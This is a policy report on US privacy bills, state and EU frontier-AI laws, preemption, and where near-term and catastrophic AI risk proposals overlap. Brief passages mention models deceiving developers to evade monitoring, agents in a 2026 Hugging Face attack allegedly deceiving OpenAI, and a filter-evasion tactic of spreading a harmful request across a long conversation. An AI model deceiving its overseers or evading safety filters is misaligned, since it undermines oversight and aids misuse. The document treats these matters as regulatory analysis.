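The best argument for a privacy law as a response to AI is that it would reduce the damage from attacks nobody can predict. AI systems are getting better at finding flaws in software, and hospitals, schools and shops cannot all defend themselves as well as a frontier developer can. But an intruder can't steal records that a company never collected or has already deleted. If a pharmacy keeps ten years of prescriptions when it needs two, deleting the other eight reduces what a thief can take by about 80%. That is true whoever the thief is and whatever model they use, so the law needs no threshold or capability test.

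A privacy law would also address together causes that separate AI rules would address one at a time. In August 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology told senators that general privacy legislation was the best way to address the root causes of online harms to minors, including harms from AI models (Common Dreams, *Senate Panel Advances Kids Online Safety Package Despite Civil Liberties Concerns*).

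Opponents of strict rules reply that data also protects people, as when banks use records of past payments to recognise fraud. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* argues that excessively strict data minimisation could impede this kind of work, and it prefers the rule in states such as Kentucky and Texas to Maryland's. This concern justifies specific exceptions, which earlier federal bills included, but it doesn't justify letting companies collect data for any purpose they disclose, because fraud prevention needs only some of that data.

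The more serious objection is that a privacy law would barely affect catastrophic risks, and making safety tests or security standards wait for one could delay them for a long time. Congress has failed for years to agree on privacy, mostly because of disputes unrelated to AI. Privacy law makes sense in a package for near-term harms, but Congress should be able to vote on rules for catastrophic risks without first settling privacy disputes such as who can sue a data broker.

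### Three federal bills

Three main bills since 2022 have proposed a general federal privacy law. They differ most in how far they would restrict companies and how much state law they would replace.

| | American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022) | American Privacy Rights Act (2024) | SECURE Data Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data minimisation | Only data necessary and proportionate for a requested product or a listed purpose | Much the same | Only data reasonably necessary for purposes the company discloses |
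| Algorithm clauses | Yearly impact assessments of risky algorithms by large companies; design evaluations before use | Similar in the first draft, with a right to refuse some automated decisions; removed in June 2024 | Right to refuse significant decisions made with no human involvement; no duty to assess |
| Preemption | State laws on the same matters, with a long list of exceptions | Much the same | Any state law that "relates to" the bill's provisions |
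| Right to sue | Yes, for actual damages and court orders, after a delay | Yes, for actual damages and court orders | No |
| Fate | Passed committee 53–2; no House vote | Committee vote cancelled; no House vote | In committee at the end of August 2026 |

The 2022 bill came closest to a House vote. As a compromise, it combined a limited right to sue, which Democrats wanted, with limits on state law, which Republicans wanted. But California's leaders objected that it would weaken their state's protections, and Nancy Pelosi, a Californian who was then Speaker of the House, shared their concern.

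The 2024 bill also began with support from leaders of both parties. In June, its sponsors removed the sections on discrimination and algorithms to save the rest of the bill, and civil rights groups turned against it. The algorithm sections, which mattered most for AI, were among the first things the sponsors gave up. House Republican leaders also opposed the bill, according to The Record's *House Republicans unveil data privacy law*. Neither bill reached a vote of the full House, according to Mondaq's *SECURE Data Act*.

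A Republican working group wrote the SECURE Data Act without Democrats. The House Energy and Commerce Committee announced it together with a separate bill for financial data in *Committees on Energy and Commerce and Financial Services Introduce Pair of Privacy*. The SECURE Data Act would cover companies with data on more than 200,000 consumers and exempt those with less than $25 million in revenue, according to DLA Piper's *Comprehensive federal privacy legislation introduced* (2026).

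Consumers would gain rights to see, correct and delete their data, and companies would need consent to use sensitive data such as health records. K&L Gates points out that a fitness app could not quietly reuse such data to train a model. But Fitzgerald warns that a consumer might give this consent by accepting long terms of service. EPIC's *America Needs a Strong Privacy Law. The SECURE Data Act Isn't It* quotes the minimisation clause, which ties the limit to the purposes "as disclosed to the consumer" and would apply Connecticut's old rule nationwide.

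The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the law, but only after giving a company 45 days to correct a violation. Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill* notes that this grace period would be a permanent part of the law. It is reasonable for minor paperwork violations but works badly for AI training, because a company could sell or train on data unlawfully for years and still have 45 days to stop once somebody noticed. Deleting the data then would not remove it from a model already trained on it.

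### The June 2026 hearing

A House subcommittee debated the bill on 3 June. The subcommittee's chairman, Gus Bilirakis, said that whether Americans' data is protected "depends entirely on which state they're in". Goodloe argued that the states had already written most of what a federal law would need, since 21 of the 22 state laws share the same basic structure. A federal law could extend the rights in those laws to the other 28 states and spare companies from following at least 29 amendments to the existing laws.

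Ashli Watts, president of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, said that different state rules could cost the economy as much as $1 trillion, including $200 billion for small businesses. These figures match a 2022 estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, which covered ten years and assumed that all 50 states would pass their own laws. The cost of 22 state laws, nearly all with the same structure, is probably much lower, though a company with no lawyers may still struggle with them.

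The bill would give some new rights to residents of Iowa, Utah and the 28 states with no general privacy law, but people in Maryland and California would lose important ones. Fitzgerald called it worse than no federal law, because it would replace strong state rules with a standard "weaker than the weakest state law". She is right about several provisions. For example, twelve states require companies to honour a browser setting that refuses the sale of data on every website, while the bill would only have the Commerce Department study whether this is feasible. But her summary is too broad, because according to Goodloe the bill would require consent for the use of sensitive data, which the laws in Iowa and Utah do not.

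The bill's effect therefore depends largely on how it preempts other laws. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero (2026), in *SECURE Data Act*, expect the "relates to" wording to displace state privacy laws, data broker registers and possibly some sector-specific laws. Reason Foundation's *The SECURE Data Act could reduce compliance costs and improve consistency*, written from a free-market perspective, also describes preemption as the bill's most consequential provision. Paul, Weiss warns that the clause could end many data breach lawsuits, which would give companies less reason to protect their data just as AI makes hacking easier. EPIC lists state rules on AI accountability among the laws at risk.

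Congress could set a minimum standard instead, as it did in the sector laws. Companies would then also have to follow stricter state rules, so the bill's supporters would lose much of the uniformity they want. A compromise would be a federal standard close to Maryland's that replaces weaker state laws and most stricter ones. EPIC supported the two earlier bills on roughly those terms, and Goodloe herself said that a federal law should be "worthy of" preempting the states.

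Some Republicans also had doubts. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) reports that Kat Cammack wanted companies to get people's clear consent before sharing their data. Cliff Bentz admitted that he scrolls through privacy policies and clicks "yes" automatically. If legislators don't read the terms, a law that relies on disclosure will not protect many other people.

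### After the November elections

The bill made little visible progress after the hearing. LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) listed no action by the end of August beyond the bill's referral to two committees on 21 April. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The bill will expire in early January 2027 unless the outgoing Congress passes it first. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it in a House their party no longer controls.

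Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee, introduced the 2022 bill and said at the hearing that a similar compromise was still possible. Democrats will need one, because their 56 senators are four short of the 60 needed to end debate on most bills, and President Trump could veto the result. Congress may also take up other bills first. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for laws on data centres, frontier model safety, cybersecurity, workers, civil rights and national security, but does not list a general privacy law.

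Narrower rules have a better chance of passing than a general privacy law. In August a Senate committee approved the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban companies from training AI models on minors' data, according to Common Dreams. Such a ban avoids many of the disputes over a general law, but developers would have to identify which users are minors, and some would probably collect more personal data to do it.

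## Which of these measures are binding law?

As of December 2026, California's S.B. 53 and the European Union's AI Act are the two laws that bind frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All four deal with frameworks, assessment and security, though the American acts mostly require developers to describe what they do. None yet requires an independent audit, but Illinois's will from 2028. The United States has no general federal privacy law.

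### The four main laws

The American entries in the table come from the acts themselves: the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The European entries combine the AI Act with the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show they comply with the act.

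| Law | Who is covered | Framework | Assessment | Security | Incident-reporting deadline | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California S.B. 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Write, publish and follow one | Publish summaries with each new model | Describe how unreleased weights are protected | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
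| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, but "in detail" | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | As in California | As in California, from 2028 | As in California | As in California, from 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
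| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Main duties above 10^25 operations or by designation; no revenue test | Required by the code | Evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks | Adequate protection of the model and its physical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

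Published summaries differ on some of these dates. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text gives a start date of 1 January 2027, while JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* gives 1 July 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) dates the Illinois governor's signature to 6 July 2026, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) dates it to 7 July. Both law firms give the same effective date for the Illinois act.

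The three state acts share most of their wording. A large developer must review its framework every year. It may weaken the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's act could become stricter without a new vote by the legislature, because it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can add reporting and publication duties. California gives its Office of Emergency Services no comparable power.

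None of the state acts requires a specific test or sets a result that would stop a model's release. A developer can wait until the day of release to publish its assessment summaries, so outsiders may not see them until customers already have the model. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, including by attacking their safeguards, and to reduce the risks they find. Meta declined to sign the Code of Practice in July 2025, but it must still meet these duties another way.

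### Which developers do the laws cover?

All three state acts use California's compute and revenue tests. A company that meets only the compute test is a "frontier developer", and one that meets both is a "large frontier developer". The revenue test counts the previous calendar year's revenue, including that of affiliates. Only large frontier developers must have a framework. The others must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. They also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

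A common estimate of the computing power needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta described a model with 405 billion parameters, trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the EU's threshold but well below the American one.

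By the estimates CSIS cites, only OpenAI and xAI had passed 10^26 operations by May 2026. Both also meet the revenue test, xAI when the revenue of its affiliate, the social network X, is included. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all earn far more than $500 million, so whether they are covered depends on the compute test. Outsiders can't apply that test reliably, because the leading companies rarely publish the number of parameters (N) and the amount of training data (D) for their newest models. The companies themselves may know they are over the threshold. Anthropic, for example, published a framework for complying with S.B. 53 in December 2025, although none of its models was on the CSIS list.

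The EU's rules cover more companies because they apply to models on the scale of Meta's, whatever the developer's revenue. Developers of smaller general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as publishing a summary of their training data.

The revenue test spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it also exempts well-funded companies with little revenue. Suppose a start-up raises $5 billion, trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and earns $40 million in a year. In California it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not need a framework. It would still have to report a critical safety incident, but it would face no fine under S.B. 53 for failing to do so, because the act sets fines only for large developers. The New York and Illinois acts have the same gap.

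An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have treated this start-up as a large developer. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) reports that that version applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Spending on training is a better guide to whether a company can build a dangerous model, but revenue is easier for a regulator to check and better indicates whether the company can afford to comply.

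### What does a compute threshold miss?

A fixed compute threshold misses capable models that developers train efficiently. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes one of that year's strongest open-weight models. The model uses 32 billion parameters for each token, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. Training took about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold and about 3% of the American one.

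More models will fall below the state acts' compute threshold as training methods improve. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train in 2026 could be matched in 2027 with about 7 × 10^25. The developer of the 2027 model would have no duties under the state acts, even though its model was just as dangerous.

Distillation creates another gap, because a developer's total apparently excludes the compute that went into a different model whose answers its own model learned from. New York's 2025 version covered some distilled models, but the amended act does not. The total also excludes the compute a model uses while working on a problem, although many models do better when they use more of it. The small specialised models that Newsom worried about in his S.B. 1047 veto may not count as foundation models.

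California's legislators wrote in S.B. 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and deliver its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change them. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that there is no guarantee the thresholds will keep up with training techniques. The European Commission can adjust its threshold without a new act, and can also cover smaller models by designating them.

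A developer can calculate compute before training starts, which is still an advantage over capability tests. A company that had to wait for test results would not know whether it needed a framework until the model existed, and some of the risk arises before then. It is probably sensible to keep compute as the first trigger and let a regulator add models that tests show to be dangerous, as the EU does.

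### When must a developer report an incident?

New York's 72 hours begin as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so it can't wait for its own investigation to finish. California allows 15 days from discovery. For most incidents, however, the definition of a "critical safety incident" matters more than the deadline. The three state acts list four kinds:

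- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out this behaviour do not count.

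It is doubtful whether the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would qualify. There were no reports of deaths or injuries, or of damage near $1 billion. Only the fourth kind could apply, and OpenAI could dispute both that its agents had deceived the company and that the attack showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A state could therefore have first learned from the news about one of the most serious AI incidents to date.

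The European code is broader. It gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of model weights), ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm.

### Penalties and enforcement

The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover. For a developer with $20 billion in yearly turnover, it would be $600 million. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be 0.005% of that turnover. A state attorney general could allege several violations at once, but the total would probably still be small beside the value of releasing a model a month early. Companies may worry more about their reputation. Only the attorney general can seek the state fines, and the New York and Illinois acts expressly bar private citizens from suing over violations.

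New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement naming their owners and contacts, and fine them $1,000 for each day it is missing. These developers share the cost of administering each act, so the state agencies depend less on yearly budgets than CAISI does.

There appears to have been no public enforcement action under S.B. 53 in its first eleven months. In February 2026, however, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking the act with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity, and the group said the company had released it without safeguards that its own framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording had been ambiguous. Because OpenAI wrote the framework,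 it may have benefited from its own ambiguous wording.

The lack of fines is weak evidence of compliance, because incident reports in California are confidential. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary, but only with anonymized and aggregated information. Because so few developers are covered, it may have to leave out a lot to keep them anonymous. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, and it does not appear to have done so yet.

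### Laws against near-term harms

The main laws on discrimination and other near-term harms have fallen behind schedule. The EU's AI Act covers high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. It requires companies to manage risks, check the quality of their data and make sure people can oversee the system. Most of these duties were due in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Colorado delayed its 2024 AI act from February to June 2026, and its revised rules on automated decisions are now due in January 2027. New York City still requires hiring audits, which have the problems described earlier.

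### What has the federal government done?

Congress has passed no law on frontier safety, and the Trump administration has mostly tried to limit what states can do. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). In December 2025 the president signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. CSIS reports that the order also outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws". An executive order can't overturn a state law. That takes a court ruling or an act of Congress, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override existing and future state laws.

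The most detailed response was the draft Great American AI Act of June 2026. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and the framework, and adds licensed auditors. It is stricter than the state acts in some ways and looser in others:

- An incident could be reportable even if nobody was hurt, so a theft of weights would no longer have to lead to an injury. But the draft leaves out models that deceive their developers.
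- Developers would have 15 days to report to CAISI, as in California, instead of 72 hours.
- A catastrophic risk would not have to come from a single incident, so many small thefts in one automated campaign would be easier to include.
- Companies with revenue of $50 million or less would not count as frontier developers, which would exempt the start-up in the earlier example.

The maximum federal fine would be $1 million per violation for each day it continues, so a large developer that went 100 days without a framework could owe $100 million. The Future of Privacy Forum still thinks the federal penalties may be less strict than the states', partly because New York and Illinois allow $3 million for repeat violations. For a violation that lasts months, the federal fine would probably be larger, unless a court also counted each day separately under state law.

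The administration's own alternative is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

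State law may give the accord some legal force that its signatories didn't intend. California's attorney general could sue a company under S.B. 53's rule against false statements if it falsely told the public that an outside auditor had checked its controls against catastrophic risk. A company that ignored the accord and said nothing couldn't be sued under that rule.

### Should federal law replace state law?

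Supporters of a single national rule point out that a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere. If Massachusetts, Michigan and other states pass their own acts, the developer will have to follow the strictest rule on each point. Legislators in one large state could then set policy for people who never voted for them. The federal government also knows more than any state about foreign spies and weapons. Fifty sets of paperwork would also burden a small company much more than Google.

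Supporters of further state regulation reply that there is no federal law to replace the state ones. When Governor Newsom signed S.B. 53, he argued for California's role "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. States can also try out rules before the whole country adopts them. CSIS notes that the most burdensome state bills failed while more modest ones passed, and the federal draft takes much of its content from the acts that passed. If Congress had banned state regulation in 2025, it would have had less experience to draw on.

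So far the state acts cost developers little extra. One framework can serve all three states, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours, or 24 when lives are at immediate risk, meets every deadline. California and New York can also let developers report under an equivalent federal rule. The argument about costs is stronger as a prediction, because new acts may not follow California's as closely as the first two did. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November 2026, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress.

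States preempt their own cities' rules, so they do not object to preemption in principle. S.B. 53 overrides city and county rules adopted after 2024 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and the Illinois act reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state. The practical question is whether federal law should let states set stricter requirements than its own.

The Great American AI Act draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which would probably suspend the three frontier acts. States could still regulate how companies offer and use AI, but the Future of Privacy Forum warns that the line between the two is hard to draw. For example, a state could require a chatbot to tell users that it isn't human, but a rule that forced the developer to retrain the model might count as regulating development.

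A temporary federal maximum is a reasonable trade if the federal rules are at least as strong as the ones they replace and somebody enforces them. Illinois residents would get more frequent audits, and residents of California and New York would get audits for the first time. But a federal agency as small as CAISI would have to do much of the work that three states now share, and states could not respond if a new danger appeared in the second year. A federal minimum would let states respond, but it would also allow the patchwork of state rules that developers want to prevent.

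Since the elections, the debate has moved towards a federal minimum that states can exceed. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would require audits nationwide and was under revision in November. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan's new version would override only less strict state laws. It would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The FRONTIER Act and the SECURE Data Act will both expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. The New York and Illinois acts take effect around the same time.

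## How far do proposals for near-term and catastrophic risks overlap, and why?

Proposals for near-term and catastrophic risks often include many of the same procedures but differ on which systems and harms those procedures should cover. For example, California's S.B. 53 and New York City's hiring law both require companies to publish information about how they checked their systems for harm. However, S.B. 53 does not cover biased hiring software, and the hiring law does not cover the theft of a frontier model.

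### How much do the proposals have in common?

CSIS compared nine texts and found that they use similar methods to govern models, including frameworks, risk assessment, mitigation and publication, but differ in what they cover. S.B. 1047 would have placed duties on operators of computing clusters and auditors as well as developers, while the acts in California and New York cover only developers. The European rules count violations of fundamental rights and serious environmental damage as reportable harms, and the American ones do not.

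The nine texts show that people who worry about catastrophes largely agree on procedure. Because all nine are about frontier models and most concentrate on severe harm, they do not show whether people who worry about discrimination agree too.

Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology come closer to answering that in *AI Governance at the Frontier*, which compares five American proposals. One of them, *Zero Trust AI Governance*, starts from present harms and concentrates on consumer protection, civil rights and competition. The AI Now Institute, EPIC and the campaign group Accountable Tech published it in 2023. The other four are OpenAI's 2023 account of its approach to frontier risk, the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, S.B. 1047, and a framework from four US senators for reducing extreme risks.

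Narayanan and colleagues listed the conditions each proposal needs in order to work. All five depend on risk management frameworks or standards, on disclosures by companies, and on developers, users and governments sharing information. Four also depend on third-party auditors with enough staff and access.

The proposals overlap much less on specific techniques. OpenAI's proposal, the senators' proposal and S.B. 1047 all include measures to prevent the theft of models, but the other two don't address it. Only two or three of the five call for watermarks on AI-generated content, or for monitoring the customers of computing companies. *Zero Trust AI Governance* would prohibit most secondary uses of personal data, which none of the other four would do.

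The proposals therefore overlap more on some of the five measures than on others. Both sides call for frameworks and outside checks, while calls to secure model weights come mostly from people worried about severe risks, and calls for privacy law from people worried about present harms. This conclusion is tentative because only one of the five proposals represents the near-term side. Leaving out a measure also doesn't imply opposition to it. The groups behind *Zero Trust AI Governance*, for example, may think model theft is a serious problem that belongs in another document.

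Agreement doesn't make a shared assumption true. If there are too few good auditors, four of the five proposals have the same problem.

Some groups have deliberately looked for common ground. The Center for AI Safety is concerned with risk to society as a whole, but its *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms* endorses three ideas from the debate about present harms: legal liability for developers, regulatory scrutiny from the design of a model onwards, and human oversight of automated decisions. Liability, for example, could compensate victims of a biased system and give companies a reason to prioritize safety. Only regulatory scrutiny resembles any of the five common measures, and the liability proposal is stronger than most of them. The possible overlap is therefore wider than the list of measures legislators have adopted.

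### What do expert surveys show?

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed experts on what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. AGI here means systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. The survey ran in spring 2023, before the American frontier bills, and 51 of the 92 experts invited replied. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each of the 50 practices proposed. Agreement reached 98% for several of them, including risk assessment before deployment and third-party audits of models.

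These figures probably overstate the agreement. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement, since people can support "audits" while imagining very different ones. Adopting a standard risk management framework, such as NIST's, scored only 1.0 on a scale from −2 to 2. A quarter of respondents said they didn't know, perhaps because the question used the unfamiliar term "enterprise risk management". Most respondents were specialists in AGI safety and governance, and about half worked at AI companies. They weren't asked which harms each practice would reduce.

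*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey completed by 76 of the 303 experts invited. Each expert rated 27 measures separately for four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons and other threats to public health, and harmful bias. For each measure, the table gives the lowest and highest share of experts, across the four risks, who agreed that it would be effective.

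| Measure | Lowest | Highest | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | 66% | 75% | 9 |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70% | 86% | 16 |
| Incident reports and sharing of security information | 70% | 91% | 21 |
| Third-party audit before deployment | 62% | 87% | 25 |
| Limits on intolerable risk, set by an outside body | 51% | 78% | 27 |
| Filtering of what goes into and comes out of a model | 51% | 84% | 33 |

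All six measures had majority support for every risk, which is direct evidence of overlap. The gaps show how evenly the experts expected each measure to work across risks. Whistleblower protection has the smallest gap, which makes sense because an employee can report almost any kind of wrongdoing. Filters have the largest, perhaps because software can recognise a request for a dangerous virus in one message, while bias or damage to public debate may be visible only across thousands of messages. In written comments, several experts similarly expected pre-deployment assessments to work better for concrete risks, such as weapons, than for diffuse ones.

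However, Uuk and colleagues asked the experts to assume favourable conditions, in which the law required each measure, companies carried it out properly and a capable regulator supervised them. New York City's hiring audits met only the first of these conditions. The experts also judged whether a measure would reduce risk, not whether it was worth the cost. Only six of them worked in industry, and 29 specialised in AI safety, compared with 14 in discrimination and bias. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules.

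A later survey casts doubt on the division between the two kinds of risk. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks, including discrimination, privacy loss and fraud. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their estimates after seeing the others' reasons. On average, they gave each of the 24 risks a more than 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming no new precautions, the experts ranked false information among the five most severe risks, alongside weapons and dangerous capabilities.

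If these experts are right, catastrophic risk planning should include familiar harms too. But their estimates look high. If the 24 risks were independent and each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71%. The risks overlap, so the combined chance the experts had in mind may be much lower. They may also have been thinking mainly of financial losses, since $100 billion in losses is a much easier threshold to reach than a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies. The survey is stronger evidence that experts see no sharp boundary between familiar harms and catastrophic risks than that discrimination has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

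### Do both kinds of risk have the same information problem?

An applicant rejected by hiring software and an official worried about biological weapons both depend on what a company chooses to tell them. The company knows how it tested its system, what went wrong and which warnings it ignored. People trying to reduce either risk therefore have reason to demand documents, incident reports and access for outsiders.

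If this explains the overlap, proposals should agree most on measures that reveal information, and they largely do. All five proposals that Narayanan and colleagues studied include disclosure and information sharing, and incident reports, audits and whistleblower protection rank near the top in the survey by Uuk and colleagues. Protecting model weights and limiting the collection of personal data, which don't inform outsiders, have less support from both sides.

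But people worried about catastrophes need deeper access to companies than civil rights groups do. Researchers can test for some kinds of discrimination without a company's help, for example by sending matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name. No comparable outside test can show whether a company monitors its own agents or has trained a secret model. A disclosure law that satisfies a civil rights group may therefore be much too weak for people worried about catastrophes.

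### Can one failure cause both kinds of harm?

The overlap may also exist because near-term and catastrophic harms can begin with the same weakness. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This is dangerous for a suicidal teenager who talks to a chatbot for hours, and it could also help a criminal who spreads a forbidden request over many messages.

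Suppose a regulator sends one team to review the safety and security of a company whose chatbot has 10 million weekly users. The team can test the models, read internal records and interview staff. It finds four problems:

| Area | What the team finds | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | The chatbot responds safely to people in crisis in 99% of short conversations but only 88% of long ones | The safety filter reads only the last 20 messages |
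| Cyber misuse | Testers who spread a request over a long conversation obtain a working attack in 18% of attempts | The safety filter reads only the last 20 messages |
| Leaked user data | Forty employees of an outside contractor can read complete conversations | An account for fixing software faults has far more access than it needs |
| Weight theft | Anyone who steals that account's password can also copy the model's weights | An account for fixing software faults has far more access than it needs |

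The four problems have two causes, and separate teams might have missed that the problems were connected. A privacy inspector could have told the company to stop the contractor's staff from reading conversations, but not noticed that the same account also gave access to the model weights. A joint review also saves effort, because all the reviewers need the list of model versions, the access records and the history of changes to the filter.

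Each risk needs a different test. For self-harm, the team needs clinicians to judge the chatbot's replies in a representative sample of conversations, because it wants to know how often ordinary users receive a bad answer. For cyber misuse, it needs skilled attackers to look for the worst case. To investigate the data leak, it has to trace where conversations go and check whether users agreed to that. For weight theft, it has to try to break in and see whether anything would stop it from copying out several terabytes.

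The same repair can also reduce one risk much more than another. Suppose the company extends the filter's memory and halves both failure rates. If 10,000 long conversations a week involve a person in crisis, the number that go wrong falls from 1,200 to 600. But an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, halving the success rate per attempt from 18% to 9% lowers the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts only from 98% (1 − 0.82^20) to 85%. A regulator concerned only with average users might approve the repair, while one concerned with determined attackers would ask for something else, such as identity checks or a less capable public model.

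Detecting danger and protecting privacy can conflict. To notice danger in a long conversation, a company has to process more text that may be very intimate, and investigators may want to keep it for weeks. Privacy advocates would prefer that the company delete it. An automated filter that deletes each conversation soon after checking it would satisfy both sides better but would leave less evidence for anyone investigating a failure.

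Common causes cannot explain all of the overlap. Software may rank job applicants unfairly because of old hiring data, and correcting that data would not prevent a cyberattack. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, note that experts also disagree about whether the failures of today's systems are small versions of those to expect from far more capable ones. They suggest a less direct connection, in which near-term harms make a society more turbulent and so more vulnerable to later dangers. This is plausible but hard to test, and it gives little guidance on which measures to choose.

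### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

People can support the same rule without sharing a theory of risk. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a practice but not on the principle behind it. For example, the drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights agreed on a list of rights although they had very different views about where rights come from.

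Stix and Maas proposed that people who disagree about theory could still agree on AI policy. They argue that people can set a theoretical dispute aside when it is unlikely to end soon and both sides face the same urgent practical problem. The dispute over catastrophic risk seems to meet the first condition, because nobody can yet settle how likely a loss of human control is. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 20% can still both want an independent audit.

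Some advocates also support these measures for national security reasons. *The Elite Eight* (2025), by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, lists AI safety ideas with broad support. The first three are audits for national security risks, published risk management frameworks and better security at AI companies. The group argues for its list mainly by citing American leadership and the threat from hostile foreign powers. Some of the support it quotes is vague. The group wants the law to require independent experts to examine every model above a capability threshold before release. It cites Google in support, but in the quoted passage Google asks the government to work with industry on standard protocols and safeguards, which could be voluntary.

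An agreement like this is most likely to break down over how strict a measure should be. The Center for AI Safety supports oversight of training data partly because it could slow "the dangerous pace of AI capabilities research". The AI Now Institute, whose work the center cites, wants developers to be accountable for their data and design choices, whether or not that slows development. Both can support a bill that requires oversight. But if a regulator proposes a quick check that catches most biased data and delays nobody, the AI Now Institute may be satisfied, while the Center for AI Safety would lose an important reason for supporting the measure.

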